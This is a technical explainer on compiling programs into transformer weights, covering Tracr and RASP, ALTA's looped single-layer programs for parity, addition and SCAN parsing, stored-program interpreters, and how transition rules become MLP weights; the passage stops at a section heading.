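# Compiling programs into transformer weights: loops, stored programs and compression after Tracr

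## What it means to compile a program into transformer weights

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It represents each token in a sequence (a word, character or other symbol) as a vector of numbers, then changes those vectors in a series of layers until they contain the answer. The computation depends on the network's weights, which are the numbers in the matrices inside each layer. Weights normally come from training, in which an optimisation procedure starts with random numbers and gradually adjusts them, over many examples, towards values that give the right outputs. Nobody chooses what an individual weight does, so researchers have to work out afterwards which algorithm a trained network follows.

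To compile a program into transformer weights, someone writes the program and runs it through a compiler, an ordinary piece of software. The compiler calculates weights that make a transformer carry out the program, without examples or training. The idea is older than transformers. According to the short history in *Spec2Weights* (2026), Towell and Shavlik compiled rules into a network's starting weights in 1994 and then trained the network from there. For transformers, the usual starting point is *Tracr*, a Google DeepMind compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built for research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Explanations of a trained network are hard to check because nobody knows the right one, but researchers can check an explanation of a compiled network against its program.

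Since late 2026, language models have offered another way to get such weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) confirmed that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can write out the weights of a small game-playing network in a single reply, without tools. Its network for the game Breakout uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and two language models independently translated it back into Python code that matched the network's move in all 49,189 game states tested. So these networks behave like compiled programs. But they are small feed-forward networks, not transformers, and there is no guarantee that the weights a language model writes from a game's source code are correct. A compiler follows a fixed procedure, and anyone can trace each weight it produces to a line of the program.

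### The residual stream, attention and the MLP

At every position in the sequence a transformer keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream. The number $d$ is its width. Stacking the vectors of all $N$ positions gives a matrix $x$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part reads $x$ and adds its result to it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

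Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them subtracts it. The residual stream therefore works as memory, and a compiler can assign its dimensions to variables much as an ordinary compiler assigns storage.

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of one or more attention heads, and each head $h$ has two matrices, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$:

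$$A^h = \mathrm{softmax}\left(x\,W_{QK}^h\,x^\top\right), \qquad \mathrm{Attn}(x) = \sum_h A^h\,x\,W_{OV}^h.$$

The product inside the brackets gives a score for every pair of positions. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their sum, so that the row becomes a set of positive weights adding up to 1. Row $i$ of $A^h$ holds the proportions in which position $i$ mixes information from all the positions, and $W_{OV}$ determines which dimensions the head copies and where it puts them. (Real implementations store each of the two matrices as a product of smaller ones, which makes no difference to the argument.)

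The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(x\,W_1)\,W_2.$$

Here $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W_1$ has one column for each hidden unit. Most versions also add constants, called biases, before and after $\sigma$. Tracr gets the same effect from a dimension of the residual stream that always contains 1.

With suitable weights an attention head performs a lookup. Suppose each position stores its own index as a one-hot encoding, a vector with a single 1 in the dimension reserved for that value, and stores in another group of dimensions the index of a position whose contents it needs. Let $W_{QK}$ contain a large number $\lambda$ wherever a wanted index meets the identical stored index, and zeros everywhere else. The score is then $\lambda$ for the position with the right address and 0 for the others, and softmax gives the right position a weight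 of

$$\frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + N - 1}.$$

At $\lambda = 100$ the numerator is about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, so for any realistic $N$ the weight rounds to 1 in floating point, and the head copies from the addressed position. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) gives the matrices for a head of this kind, which copies one bit to each position from its left neighbour. If several positions match, they share the weight equally and the head returns their average. If none matches, all the scores are equal and the head returns a useless average over the whole sequence, so a compiler has to guard against that case.

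### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language in which every operation has a counterpart in a transformer. A RASP program works on sequences that are all as long as the input, starting from `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise operations such as `indices + 1` compute a new value at each position from values at the same position, as an MLP does. The operation `select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries under some condition and returns an $N \times N$ table of true and false values. The operation `aggregate` takes such a table and averages, at each position, the selected values of another sequence. A `select` followed by an `aggregate` corresponds to an attention head. On the input "hey", `select(indices, indices,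 <)` marks the positions before each position, and aggregating `indices + 1` over that table gives 0, 1 and 1.5. The first value is 0 by default because the first position selects nothing. These two operations are the only way to move information between positions, so a RASP program can only move it in ways that attention could. Weiss et al. used the language to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, but considered calculating the actual weights beyond their scope.

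### Compiling frac_prevs

Tracr does that calculation. The standard example is a program named `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far, the current one included, that are equal to "x":

```
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
is_x = (tokens == "x")
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiler turns it into weights in six steps.

1. It traces the program and builds a graph of the operations. The graph starts at `tokens` and `indices` and ends at the output, `frac_prevs`, with `is_x` in between.

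2. It works out which values each variable can take. The vocabulary is finite and so is the maximum length of the input, so every variable has a finite list of possible values: 0 and 1 for `is_x`, and for `frac_prevs` on inputs of up to four tokens the fractions 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. The method is a rough one and sometimes lists values that never occur, which wastes space but does no harm. The compiler needs the list because it stores variables as one-hot encodings unless the programmer asks for a plain number. For `is_x` a plain number is the sensible choice, since the next operation averages it.

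3. It translates each operation into a piece of transformer, without regard to the others. The comparison with "x" becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table from tokens to 0 or 1. The `select` and `aggregate` become an attention head. For `prevs` the compiler puts a 1 into $W_{QK}$ at every place where the row stands for index $i$, the column stands for index $j$, and $j \le i$. It then multiplies the matrix by 100, so that permitted positions score 100 and the rest score 0. $W_{OV}$ copies the number in `is_x` into the dimension for `frac_prevs`.

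4. It assigns the pieces to layers. The head needs `is_x`, so it has to come after the MLP. Each layer begins with attention, however, which means that the attention part of the first layer has nothing to do, and neither does the MLP of the second. The model has two layers (four, in the count of Lindner and colleagues, who number attention and MLP parts separately), and half of its parts are idle.

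5. It lays out the residual stream by giving every variable its own set of dimensions, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network. At this stage the model exists in an intermediate language called Craft, in which dimensions still have names.

6. It merges pieces that run side by side in the same layer, splits $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ into the smaller matrices that standard transformer code expects, and writes out the numbers.

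The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, which consists of one-hot encodings of the token and its position, and the constant 1 that stands in for biases. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs` as plain numbers, and are empty until the layers fill them. The computation on the input "xacx" goes as follows.

| Index | Token | `is_x`, after the first layer | Indices averaged in the second layer | `frac_prevs` |
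|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

One of the input dimensions marks an extra token that Tracr places at the beginning of every sequence. This token handles positions that select nothing, which RASP allows even though softmax weights must add up to 1. Tracr gives it a score of 50, halfway between the 100 of a selected position and the 0 of an unselected one. If a position selects anything, the extra token's weight is negligible, since it is smaller than a selected position's by a factor of $e^{50}$. Otherwise the extra token takes effectively all the weight, and the head returns the default.

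With a score of 100, the same token can be used for counting. The head then always selects it, and if the head also selects $w$ other positions, the token gets $1/(1+w)$ of the attention. An MLP can recover $w$ from that share. Tracr's sorting program uses this method to count how many tokens are less than or equal to each token, which gives the token's place in the sorted order. A second layer then moves the token there.

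### Where the construction runs out

The depth of a compiled model depends more on the longest chain of operations that need one another's results than on the number of operations. Lindner and colleagues compile a program that runs `frac_prevs` twice, for opening and for closing brackets, and subtracts one fraction from the other. It fits into the same two layers because the two runs happen in parallel and the otherwise idle MLP at the end does the subtraction. Neither RASP nor Tracr has loops whose length depends on the input, so to repeat a step once per token, the programmer must write out every repetition. Each repetition takes up its own layers, and the number of repetitions is fixed before the model sees any input. Shaw and colleagues responded to this limitation with ALTA, a language and compiler that reuses one layer as often as the program requires.

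MLPs have a different problem when a function depends on several one-hot variables together. For two variables, Tracr builds hidden units for all pairs of values and looks up the answer for each pair. It handles more variables by repeating the procedure. With $N$ variables of $K$ values each, a full table has $K^N$ entries, so six variables with ten values each need a million entries, even if a few rules would describe the function.

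The network also grows wider, because each variable keeps its dimensions through every layer. A value that one layer produces and the next one consumes still occupies space in all the others. In `frac_prevs`, the dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c" contribute nothing to the answer, and each token added to the vocabulary or position added to the maximum length would add another dimension. Trained networks appear to use their dimensions far more efficiently, and Lindner and colleagues experimented with compressing compiled models into fewer dimensions.

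A single head can express only some conditions. To require that two conditions hold at once, a compiler can add their score matrices. A position then scores 2 if it meets both conditions and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold between 1 and 2 separates the cases. Adding the matrices fails for "either condition", because positions that meet one condition score 1 and positions that meet both score 2. After multiplication by 100, the positions that score 2 take practically all the weight, although all these positions should be weighted equally. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the two conditions concern separate variables, no other choice of matrix avoids this, apart from some very restricted conditions. An MLP can solve the problem by first combining the variables into pairs, but this requires a one-hot encoding whose size is the product of the two variables' sizes. Tracr leaves this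 step to the programmer. The blog post *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes an attempt to compile a transformer that computes a cryptographic hash. Because "or" was missing, the program had to be rewritten without it. A worse problem was that on sequences longer than about 400 tokens, the compiled model became too imprecise to distinguish ones from zeros, while the hash works on blocks of 512 bits. The weights were eventually set by hand.

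Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size and which trained language models almost always include. Rescaling would change the values that a compiled program stores. In `frac_prevs`, for example, the fraction 1/3 is stored as 0.333 in one dimension, and rescaling would change it by an amount that depends on everything else stored at that position. ALTA also omits normalisation, to keep compilation simple. The omission is not a problem for a free-standing model, but it makes it harder to put a compiled part into an existing language model.

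Even with a better compiler, somebody still has to write down the whole algorithm. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to program a strong language model in RASP or any other language, and Lindner and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever compile one. The same difficulty affects the networks that GPT-6 Astra writes. On handwritten digits, where there is no obvious program to write, these networks scored 50% on average in tests by Goworek and colleagues, compared with 82% for a simple classifier that compares images with fitted templates. Some later systems partly avoid the requirement by compiling an open program, in which a learned network supplies the missing pieces.

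### A program in the weights, or a program as data

In everything described so far, the program exists only as weights, so counting "a" instead of "x" means running the compiler again and loading a different network. The alternative is to compile an interpreter, a transformer whose fixed weights carry out instructions, and supply the program as part of its input. Ordinary computers work this way, with a fixed processor and the program stored in memory next to the data.

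*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a transformer of this second type. Some positions hold data and others hold instructions. Each pass through the eight layers executes one instruction, and the output becomes the next input until the program halts. The same weights run a sorting program and a game of Snake. The attention head that fetches the next instruction uses the lookup explained above. Its query comes from the program counter, which stores the address of that instruction, and its keys come from the position codes. Turkcan contrasts this design with an interpreter by Tzamos, which also keeps the program out of the weights but receives it as input tokens and writes out a growing record of the execution.

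If the program is in the weights, a longer chain of operations requires a deeper network, but a single pass gives the answer. An interpreter stays the same size however long the program runs, but it needs more passes, one per instruction in Turkcan's design. It also needs room for the program, and the default configuration of that design accepts at most 928 instructions. The choice also affects interpretability. A researcher who fully understood the weights of compiled `frac_prevs` would know that the model computes a running fraction, but would learn only the instruction set from an interpreter's weights, not the task it is running.

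The two arrangements can be combined, since an interpreter is itself a program that someone has to put into weights. Shaw and colleagues wrote an interpreter for SUBLEQ as an ALTA program and compiled it with their own compiler. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps if the result is zero or negative. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) instead puts both an encoded program and a fixed interpreter in the weights. The transformer first writes the program out into its own context, and the interpreter then decodes and executes it. Systems therefore have to be classified by where the task's program is during execution. This construction runs a stored program, because the program is in the context when it is executed, even though no user supplied it.

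## Loops: repeating one layer until the program halts

Tracr gives every repetition of a step its own layers. ALTA instead compiles the whole program into a single layer, with one set of attention heads and one MLP, which the transformer applies repeatedly to its own output. Each application carries out one step of the loop, so the program's running time is the number of times the transformer applies the layer.

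The architecture is older than ALTA. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) trained transformers that repeat one shared layer and revise the vectors at all positions in every step. The number of steps can differ between positions. Once a position halts, the model copies its vector unchanged until all positions have halted or the model reaches a maximum number of steps.

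Trained models of this kind learn their halting rule. *LT2* (2026) describes the usual mechanism: after each pass, a small learned unit turns the vector at a position into a number between 0 and 1, and the position halts once its numbers add up to at least 0.99. Dehghani and colleagues found that, on a set of questions about short stories, their model spent an average of 2.3 steps per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. ALTA instead uses an exact test, in which the programmer names a variable and a value, and a position halts when the variable takes that value.

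### The parts of an ALTA program

A program starts with a list of variables, and every position in the sequence has its own copy of each. There are three kinds:

- A categorical variable holds an integer from a fixed range, as a one-hot encoding.
- A numerical variable holds a real number, in a single dimension.
- A set variable holds a set of integers from a fixed range, as a vector with a 1 for every member.

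A variable's starting value can be a constant, or it can depend on the token at that position or on the position's index.

The attention heads run next. The programmer defines each head by naming a query variable, a key variable and a value variable, and the head writes its result to an output variable that no other head uses. At position $i$, the head selects every position whose key equals the query at $i$, or belongs to it if the query is a set. If the value variable is numerical, the head averages its values at the selected positions, as in RASP. If it is categorical, the head must select exactly one position, because the average of two different one-hot vectors doesn't represent any value. If the head selects no position or more than one, the categorical output is undefined. ALTA's interpreter, which runs a program symbolically without building a transformer, stops with an error if a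 later step uses an undefined value. Tracr's extra token supplies a default in such cases, but an ALTA programmer has to avoid them.

RASP's `select` accepts any comparison, such as the `<=` in `frac_prevs`, but ALTA's heads can only test for equality or membership. Set variables provide a way around this limit. To reproduce `frac_prevs`, position $i$ would hold the set $\{0, 1, \dots, i\}$ as its query, and the head would select every position whose index is in that set. The set needs one dimension for each position in the longest permitted input.

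The last part is the MLP function, which reads the variables at one position and updates some of them. The programmer can write it in ordinary Python. ALTA runs the code on every combination of values and turns the results into transition rules, each of which sets one variable when its conditions on the variables hold.

Looping also requires erasing old values, which Tracr doesn't need to do because only one layer writes to each variable. In ALTA, the same head writes to the same dimensions in every pass, and the transformer would add each new value to the old one in the residual stream. ALTA therefore generates extra transition rules that erase every head's output at the end of each pass.

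### Parity, one bit at a time

The parity of a binary sequence is 1 if the sequence contains an odd number of ones and 0 if the number is even. Shaw and colleagues compute it with a program that carries a running parity from left to right. It has four variables besides the outputs of its heads:

- `parity` starts as the input bit.
- `done` starts as 1 at position 0 and as 0 everywhere else.
- `idx` holds the position's own index.
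- `idx_left` holds the index of the position to the left (position 0, which has no left neighbour, points to itself).

Two heads use `idx_left` as the query and `idx` as the key, so each position looks up its left neighbour. One of them copies the neighbour's `parity` into `parity_left`, and the other copies its `done` into `done_left`. In outline, the MLP function is:

```
if done is 0 and done_left is 1:
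    set parity to (parity_left XOR parity)
    set done to 1
```

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. A position halts when its `done` is 1. On the input 1, 0, 1 the variables take these values:

| Position | Start: `parity`, `done` | Layer 1 reads: `parity_left`, `done_left` | After layer 1: `parity`, `done` | Layer 2 reads: `parity_left`, `done_left` | After layer 2: `parity`, `done` |
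|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

In the first layer, position 0 is already done, so position 1 combines its own bit with position 0's. Position 2 has to wait, because the parity it reads from position 1 does not yet include position 0. In the second layer that value is final, so position 2 combines 1 with 1, gets 0 and halts. The output is 1, 1, 0, where each value is the parity of the sequence up to that position, so the last value is the parity of the whole sequence. An input of $N$ bits takes $N - 1$ applications of the layer.

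The variable `done` keeps the steps in order. Every position runs the same weights in every pass, so without `done` each position would keep combining its bit with its neighbour's, whether or not the neighbour's value was final. In a Tracr model, a layer's place in the stack determines when its operation happens. An ALTA program repeats one layer, so it has to track its progress in variables.

This version still has a maximum length because the index variables are one-hot encodings, so the compiler has to reserve a dimension for each index. A second version uses no indices. It puts a start token in front of the sequence and marks only that token as done, and its heads attend to the position immediately to the left. A transformer can attend this way by adding a bias to the attention scores that depends on the distance between two positions. The second version handles sequences of any length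 with four binary variables and seven transition rules.

Shaw and colleagues also wrote a parity program that needs only one layer. Its head counts the ones by the same method as Tracr's sorting program, and the MLP looks up whether the count is odd. But the lookup needs rules for every possible count, so the network fails on inputs with more ones than the programmer provided for. The sequential program avoids this limit because it doesn't use a lookup table of counts, but it needs an extra pass for every extra bit.

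### From a head to four matrices

The compiled form of a head is easiest to see in the version with indices. For inputs of up to three bits, `parity`, `done` and the two head outputs take two dimensions each, and `idx` and `idx_left` take three each, so the residual stream has 14 dimensions. The compiler splits the matrices of the previous section into $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. For the head that fills `parity_left`, the published version by Shaw and colleagues gives these entries, with zeros everywhere else:

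| Matrix | Size | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|
| Query, $W_Q$ | 14 × 3 | $\lambda$ where the row for `idx_left` = $k$ meets column $k$ |
| Key, $W_K$ | 14 × 3 | $\lambda$ where the row for `idx` = $k$ meets column $k$ |
| Value, $W_V$ | 14 × 2 | 1 where the row for `parity` = $b$ meets column $b$ |
| Output, $W_O$ | 2 × 14 | 1 where row $b$ meets the column for `parity_left` = $b$ |

At position 2, for example, `idx_left` is 1, so multiplying the position's vector by $W_Q$ gives the query $(0, \lambda, 0)$. The keys of the three positions are $(\lambda, 0, 0)$, $(0, \lambda, 0)$ and $(0, 0, \lambda)$, so the scores are 0, $\lambda^2$ and 0, and softmax puts nearly all the weight on position 1. $W_V$ picks out the two dimensions that hold the parity of position 1, and $W_O$ puts them into the dimensions for `parity_left` at position 2.

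The sharpness parameter $\lambda$ controls how closely softmax approximates the interpreter's choice to either select a position or ignore it. The weight on the matching position follows the lookup formula of the previous section, with $\lambda^2$ in place of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ with three positions, the weight is only 0.58, so `parity_left` would be a blend of all three bits. At $\lambda = 3$, the weight is 0.9998 with three positions but 0.89 with a thousand. The default of 100 gives a match a score of 10,000 and leaves the other positions with effectively no weight. Precision matters in a loop because any error in one pass carries into the next.

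### Adding numbers of any length

ALTA's addition program works like column addition on paper. For 34 + 56, the input is a start token, the digits 3 and 4, a plus sign, the digits 5 and 6, and an end token. The model returns 9 and 0 at the positions of the 5 and the 6.

The program has three pointers. Two mark the current digit of each number, and the third marks where the next digit of the answer goes. Each pointer is a binary variable that is 1 at the position it points to and 0 everywhere else. Four heads read the token and the three pointer values from the position immediately to the right. Two more heads copy the current digit of each number to every position.

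A variable called `step` records which of three phases the program is in. In the first phase, the program places a pointer at the last digit of each number. The last digit of the first number has the plus sign to its right, and the last digit of the second has the end token to its right. In the second phase, each pass adds the two current digits and the carry. In the example, the first of these passes gives 4 + 6 = 10, so the position under the output pointer stores 0 and every position stores a carry of 1. No head has to pass the carry along, because all positions receive the same digits and do the same sum. To move a pointer left, each position copies the pointer value of its right neighbour. The next pass gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, with nothing to carry. When the first pointer reaches the start token, the program enters its last phase, writes the final carry in front of the answer and halts.

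Shaw and colleagues report that adding two numbers takes $N + 2$ passes through the layer, where $N$ is the number of digits in the larger number. Their printed program seems to take one more pass, which only registers that the pointer has reached the start token. The compiled network has 884 hidden units in the part of its MLP that applies the rules. Since the program uses no absolute positions, the same weights work for numbers of any length. On sampled pairs of numbers of 1 to 50 digits, the compiled model got every sum right.

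### Parsing commands in up to 512 layers

SCAN, a benchmark by Lake and Baroni, tests whether a model can combine familiar words in new ways. The model has to translate simple English commands into sequences of actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. The ALTA program for SCAN first parses the command and then produces the actions from the parse.

For the first part it uses a standard method called shift-reduce parsing. The parser keeps a stack, a list of symbols to which it adds and from which it removes only at one end. In each pass it compares the top of the stack with the rules of the grammar. If a rule fits, the parser replaces the matching symbols with the symbol for the phrase they form (a reduce) and records the rule in a parse tree. If none fits, it moves the next word of the command onto the stack (a shift). With NT as the symbol for a phrase, "jump twice" takes four actions:

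| Action | Stack | Rules in the parse tree | Words left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | none | jump, twice |
| Shift | jump | none | twice |
| Reduce | NT | NT → jump | twice |
| Shift | NT, twice | NT → jump | none |
| Reduce | NT | NT → jump; NT → NT twice | none |

The program then walks through the tree and writes out the actions. Under the rule for "twice", it writes out the actions of the inner phrase two times.

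A transformer has no stack or tree, so the program builds them from positions in the sequence, with extra memory tokens added to the input to make room. The program stores the index of the next free place on the stack in a variable, and the MLP uses it to calculate the indices of the top three symbols. Attention heads look up those symbols and the next word of the command the same way the parity program looks up its left neighbour. Some memory tokens also hold the output, which can be longer than the command.

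Each shift or reduce takes one pass, and walking the tree takes many more, so the longest examples need up to 512 applied layers. Shaw and colleagues think a more efficient program probably exists. Theirs compiles to 13 attention heads and fewer than 2,000 hidden units, and the compiled model translates every command in the dataset correctly. Their SUBLEQ interpreter, also written in ALTA, uses similar lookups and takes three passes per instruction.

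### Hidden loops and written tokens

Language models usually get extra steps of computation from chain of thought, in which they write intermediate results as tokens before they answer and read those tokens back as input. This is also a loop, and earlier researchers had used it to run RASP programs with repetition. Shaw and colleagues chose hidden loops instead, partly because a model typically needs examples of the intermediate steps to learn chain of thought. Each written token is a discrete choice, and the gradients used in training cannot pass through it. They also note that writing tokens can be inefficient for some algorithms.

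How many steps a hidden loop saves depends on the computation. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) represent a computation as a graph in which each node is an operation and the arrows show which results it needs. They prove that a model that writes tokens can evaluate the graph one node at a time, in a number of steps proportional to the number of nodes. A looped transformer can handle all nodes at the same level together, so it needs a number of passes proportional to the length of the longest chain of nodes. However, their construction requires a larger model, with a number of parameters that grows with the graph.

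ALTA's sequential parity program gains nothing from this, because its $N - 1$ XOR operations form a single chain. The operations can also be arranged as a tree, in which the first level combines neighbouring bits, the next combines those results in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 bits, the tree still has 1,023 operations but only ten levels. A loop that follows the tree could finish in about ten passes, while a model that writes out one result at a time would still need about a thousand tokens.

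A pass through a hidden loop also involves more arithmetic than writing a token. Each pass of the sequential parity program updates all $N$ positions but changes the parity at only one. A model that writes tokens computes one new position per step and keeps earlier results in a cache. Xu and Sato argue that a pass and a token-writing step still take about as long, because reading from the cache leaves much of the hardware idle and recomputing the whole sequence does not.

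Each token a transformer writes adds a position to the sequence, so writing tokens provides memory as well as time, while a loop that writes no tokens has only the positions it starts with. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a looped transformer can reproduce $m$ steps of another transformer's chain of thought in $m$ passes if its input ends with $m$ dummy tokens. A counter in the residual stream ensures that each pass changes only the position whose turn it is. The looped model needs a constant number of extra layers and heads, and slightly more width. The dummy tokens serve the same purpose as the memory tokens in the SCAN program.

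The two loops can also be combined. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs transformers that run $L$ hidden loops as well as writing tokens. When such a model simulates a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer), it needs only $1/L$ of the tokens and context required without hidden loops, as long as $L$ is not too large relative to the memory the machine uses. ALTA programs could also run in a model that writes tokens, using the same language and compiler, but Shaw and colleagues did not analyse that case.

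A model can choose the tokens it writes at random, an advantage that no number of deterministic passes can replace. Xu and Sato show that random choices let a model estimate the number of solutions to some problems for which an exact count is infeasible, and sample from distributions that a deterministic loop cannot represent.

### Numbers and probabilities

ALTA programs make no random choices, and their output variable must be categorical. The compiled model therefore ends with a one-hot vector and returns the value that the vector marks. A language model instead assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it predicts the next token. ALTA has no convenient way to express such a distribution, which rules out most of what language models do with uncertain or ambiguous text.

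Arithmetic on real numbers is the other weak point. An attention head can average numerical values, but the result must be rounded to one of a list of values fixed in advance by the programmer before the MLP can use it. The transition rules treat each of these values as a separate case, so a function of a number becomes a table, and finer precision requires more rules. Shaw and colleagues give the example of Chiang and Cholak's method for computing parity in two layers, with weights that do not depend on the length of the input, apart from those that encode position. The method relies on numerical calculations that become more delicate as the input grows. In ALTA it would need more rules for longer inputs, so a program can implement it only up to a length fixed in advance.

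## Rules instead of lookup tables in the MLP

Tracr's lookup tables need a hidden unit for every combination of values, while ALTA needs one for each transition rule. Shaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that checks whether a string belongs to a vocabulary. Suppose the string has $N$ characters, each stored in a variable with $K$ possible values, and the vocabulary contains $V$ strings. A lookup table needs $K^N$ hidden units, but a set of rules needs only $V$.

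For words of five letters, $K = 26$ and $N = 5$, so the table has $26^5 = 11{,}881{,}376$ entries. A vocabulary of 5,000 words needs 5,000 rules of this kind:

```
if the letters are t, i, g, e, r and known is 0:
    set known to 1
```

The other 11,876,376 strings need no rule. The variable `known` starts at 0 and stays 0 if no rule applies, because the MLP then adds nothing to the residual stream. For six-letter words, the table would grow to about 309 million entries, while 5,000 words would still need 5,000 rules, each with one more condition.

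A rule can also leave variables out. If the program had to accept every string that begins with "q", one rule about the first letter would replace 456,976 table entries. The saving disappears when the answer always depends on every variable. Suppose one position held 20 one-bit variables, and the MLP had to compute their parity in a single step. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so no rule could leave a bit out. Each of the 524,288 combinations with an odd number of ones would need its own rule. The sequential parity program avoids this by combining only two bits per pass.

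### How a rule becomes weights

The first section's function $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has the usual name ReLU. ALTA uses a clipped ReLU, which also replaces anything above 1 with 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \max(0, \min(1, z)).$$

With a vector of biases $b$, the part of the MLP that applies the rules is

$$h = \sigma(x\,W_1 + b), \qquad x \leftarrow x + h\,W_2.$$

Each rule has one column in $W_1$, one entry in $b$, one hidden unit in $h$ and one row in $W_2$. Take a rule with $n$ conditions, each of which requires some variable to have a particular value. The compiler puts a 1 into the rule's column of $W_1$ in the dimension of each required value and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying $x$ by that column counts how many conditions hold. If $m$ of them hold and the bias is $1 - n$, the hidden unit receives

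$$m + 1 - n.$$

This is 1 if all the conditions hold, 0 if exactly one fails, and negative if more than one fails. After the clipped ReLU, the hidden unit is 1 when the rule applies and 0 when it does not. (An ordinary ReLU would give the same result here, because the sum never exceeds 1. The clipping matters for numerical variables.)

The rule's row in $W_2$ contains a 1 in the dimension of the new value and a −1 in the dimension of the old one. When the hidden unit is 1, the MLP adds this row to the residual stream, which removes the old value and inserts the new one.

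The compiler must know in advance which value to subtract, so every rule must test the old value of the variable it changes. That is why the vocabulary rule tests whether `known` is 0. This requirement can multiply the number of rules. If a variable has ten possible values, a program needs nine rules to set it to 7, one for each other value it might hold.

Two rules for the same variable must also never apply at once. If two rules both changed `done` from 0 to 1, the MLP would add both rows, leaving −1 in the dimension for 0 and 2 in the dimension for 1.

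### One step of the parity program by hand

The parity program from the previous section compiles to seven rules. The right-hand columns of the table show them applied to a position where `parity` is 1, `parity_left` is 1, `done` is 0 and `done_left` is 1. Position 2 is in this state in the second layer on the input 1, 0, 1.

| Rule | Conditions | Effect | Conditions met, plus bias | Hidden unit |
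|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `parity` = 0 | `parity` becomes 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `parity` = 1 | `parity` becomes 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `done` becomes 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | `parity_left` = 0 | erase `parity_left` | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 5 | `parity_left` = 1 | erase `parity_left` | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
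| 6 | `done_left` = 0 | erase `done_left` | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 7 | `done_left` = 1 | erase `done_left` | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |

XOR has four cases, but only two of them need rules, because combining a bit with 0 leaves it unchanged. To erase a variable, a rule subtracts the old value and adds nothing, so all the variable's dimensions become zero. Rules 2, 3, 5 and 7 apply, and the MLP adds up their rows of $W_2$:

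| Dimension | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parity` = 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| `parity` = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `parity_left` = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `parity_left` = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `done` = 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `done` = 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| `done_left` = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `done_left` = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The position now has a parity of 0 and is done, as the program requires. The index variables `idx` and `idx_left` appear in no rule, so their weights in the MLP are all zero. A table over all six variables would need 144 entries for sequences of up to three bits and 6,400 for sequences of up to 20 bits, but the number of rules stays at seven.

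The MLP does not correct errors in its input. If an imprecise attention head had delivered `parity_left` as 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, the hidden unit for rule 2 would be 0.9, and the new parity would be 0.9 and 0.1. This is why the heads need a large $\lambda$.

### Why the attention outputs have to go

Four of the seven rules only erase what the heads have written. Without them the program gives wrong answers, for example on the input 1, 1, 1. In the first layer, position 2 reads a parity of 1 from position 1 but cannot use it yet, because position 1 is not done. Position 1 changes its parity to 0 in the same layer, so in the second layer the head at position 2 writes a 0, encoded as (1, 0). If the old vector (0, 1) is still there, the residual connection adds the two and `parity_left` becomes (1, 1).

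This vector satisfies both `parity_left` = 1 and `parity_left` = 0. Rule 2 applies and changes the parity at position 2 from 1 to 0, although three ones have a parity of 1. If the old value is erased, neither of the first two rules applies and the parity correctly stays at 1.

The same error would occur if rule 5 tested `done_left` instead of `parity_left`. In the first layer, `done_left` is 0 at position 2, so the rule would not apply just when there is a 1 to erase. In the weights Shaw and colleagues published, the only 1 in rule 5's column is in the row for `parity_left` = 1, which confirms the condition in the table.

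### Numbers and sets

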